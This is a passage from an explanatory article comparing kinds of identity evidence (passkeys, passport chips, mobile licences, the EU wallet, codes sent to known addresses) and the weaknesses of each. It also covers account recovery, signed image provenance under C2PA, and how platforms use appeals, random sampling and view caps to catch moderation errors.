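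A passkey signature shows that someone used the key registered to this account, which is often what a service needs to know. No authority vouches for the user, so the signature doesn't show the person's name or whether the person who registered the key was entitled to the account. Many passkeys sync through an account with a company such as Apple or Google, so their security depends partly on how hard that account is to take over.

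The FIDO Alliance reported in December 2024 that more than 15 billion online accounts could use passkeys. That figure includes accounts whose owners have never created a passkey.

A simpler method is to send a code or link to the email address or phone number already on the account. This would have stopped the Instagram takeovers, in which the reset links went to addresses the attackers had supplied. A correct reply shows that someone can read messages sent there. That person may be a criminal who has broken into the mailbox or persuaded a phone company to transfer the number. A convincing caller can also get the real owner to read the code aloud.

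| Evidence | Who vouches for it | What a successful check shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport chip | The issuing state | The data is unchanged and, if the chip can sign a random number, it isn't a copy | Whether the applicant is the holder, and whether someone deceived the passport office |
| Mobile driving licence | The licensing agency | The agency issued these details to this phone | Who is holding the phone, and how carefully the agency checked |
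| EU wallet | The issuer of each document | The document's data is genuine | Who is presenting it |
| Passkey | The service, which registered the key | Someone used the account's own key | The user's legal identity, and whether the right person registered the key |
| Message to a known address | The service, from its own records | Someone can read messages sent there | Who that person is |

### People without the right document or phone

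Only 53 per cent of Americans have a valid passport, and in West Virginia about 20 per cent do, according to the consultancy InterVISTAS. A service that accepted only passport chips would therefore exclude nearly half the country. Mobile licences could reach more people, since InterVISTAS estimates that 91 per cent of Americans have both a smartphone and a driving licence. But if the same percentage applied to the 99,000 honest owners in the earlier recovery example, about 8,900 of them could not use a mobile licence, even if every state offered one.

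Privacy groups also object that some of these systems could enable tracking. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union warns in PBS's *What to know as your driver's license gets a digital upgrade* that the standard many US states are adopting could let the government track where people use their licence if the verifier fetches the data from a government server instead of the phone. European groups have similar fears about the EU wallet, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026). GDPRLocal's *EU Digital Identity Wallet* reports that the groups EDRi and epicenter.works complained in March that draft rules weakened the promise of untraceability and added mandatory facial biometrics.

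Uploading a photo of a passport, the usual alternative, isn't private either. It reveals everything on the page, and anyone who gets the file can try to use it elsewhere, as happened to the flat-hunters in the ABN AMRO case. A signed proof of age that reveals nothing else would be an improvement, provided that nobody can link its uses together.

### Recovery can undo a strong login

An account is only as secure as the easiest way into it. Suppose a service introduces passkeys but lets anyone who has lost theirs recover the account with a selfie. If its gatekeeper model accepts 2 per cent of impostors, an impostor who chooses recovery has a 2 per cent chance of getting in on the first try, however strong the passkeys are.

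One phone may hold a customer's passkey, mobile licence and wallet, and also receive the codes sent by text message. A customer who loses the phone loses all of this evidence at once, just when they need to prove who they are. The service is then under pressure to accept a picture and an explanation it can't verify. Synced passkeys help if the customer can still get into the account that syncs them. Otherwise, the customer must first recover that account through its provider.

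A customer who loses their phone can still read their passport's chip with a replacement phone. But the passport can prove their name without proving that a particular account is theirs. If someone opened a social media account under a pseudonym, the service has no recorded name or face to compare with the chip unless the owner provided one earlier, while still logged in. Owners who value anonymity may reasonably refuse to provide either.

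The service can prepare for recovery in ways that reveal less. It can ask customers to register a second passkey on a separate device or print a recovery code, but many won't do either. For customers who have nothing left, the service has to choose between locking out some real owners permanently and accepting weaker evidence. If it accepts weaker evidence, it can limit the damage by restoring access in stages. A bank might let a recovered customer see their balance immediately but wait a week before allowing payments to new recipients, while it sends warnings to every address on record. An impostor could still read private information during that week.

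### A signed photo can still break the rules

The closest thing content approval has to a passkey is a signed record of where an image came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and Sony, publishes a standard for such records. A camera that supports it signs a hash of the picture along with details such as the time of capture. Editing software can add a signed entry for each change.

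Signed provenance records could help a gatekeeper model detect some adversarial images. If an attacker alters a signed photo without recording the change, the photo no longer matches the hash in its record. But an attacker can also delete the record, and a platform can't reject every image without one, because most pictures have no record and many websites and apps remove it from those that do.

A valid record doesn't prove that the scene was real, because a camera can take a genuine photo of a fake picture. The signing device can also be at fault. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer found that one of its cameras could sign an image it shouldn't.

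Even a perfect record wouldn't settle whether to publish a picture. In 2016, Facebook removed the 1972 photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, then restored it after protests. The dispute was over whether a rule against child nudity should apply to a historic picture of war, not whether the photo was real, so a signature couldn't have resolved it. Signed evidence can settle some narrower questions, such as whether an advertiser is a registered company, but a person or system still has to interpret the rule.

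### Appeals, delay and sampling

Such judgements will sometimes be wrong, so a platform needs ways to find and reverse the errors. Appeals find many. According to the *Annual Report 2021* (2022) of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, the board asked Meta to reconsider 130 shortlisted cases, and Meta concluded that its original decision had been wrong in 51. The board issued 20 rulings that year and overturned Meta in 14.

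The board deliberately picks difficult and important cases out of more than a million requests, so these figures don't mean that Meta gets 39 or 70 per cent of its decisions wrong. The European Commission has published figures for a less selective process. In the first half of 2025, independent dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes over content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. People who take a dispute that far probably have better arguments than most, so this isn't an overall error rate either. Both sets of figures show that review changes a large share of contested decisions.

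But appeals mostly correct false rejections, since a scammer whose advertisement is approved won't complain. To find false acceptances, the platform has to check a random sample of what it approved. Suppose it approves a million items, reviews 1,000 of them and finds 12 that break the rules. The best estimate is then 12,000 bad items, and the true number is probably between about 6,000 and 21,000. The platform can use such samples to see whether its gatekeeper is getting worse, but any particular bad item has only a one in 1,000 chance of being reviewed.

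A platform can limit the harm from items it fails to catch by releasing new items slowly. If a scam advertisement reaches 50,000 people an hour and the platform removes it after six hours, 300,000 people have seen it. A cap of 1,000 views an hour for new advertisers would reduce that to 6,000. But honest newcomers would also have to wait for their audience, and for urgent news the delay could do as much damage as a wrongful removal. Removal also doesn't undo all the harm, since viewers may have saved the picture or already sent the scammer money.
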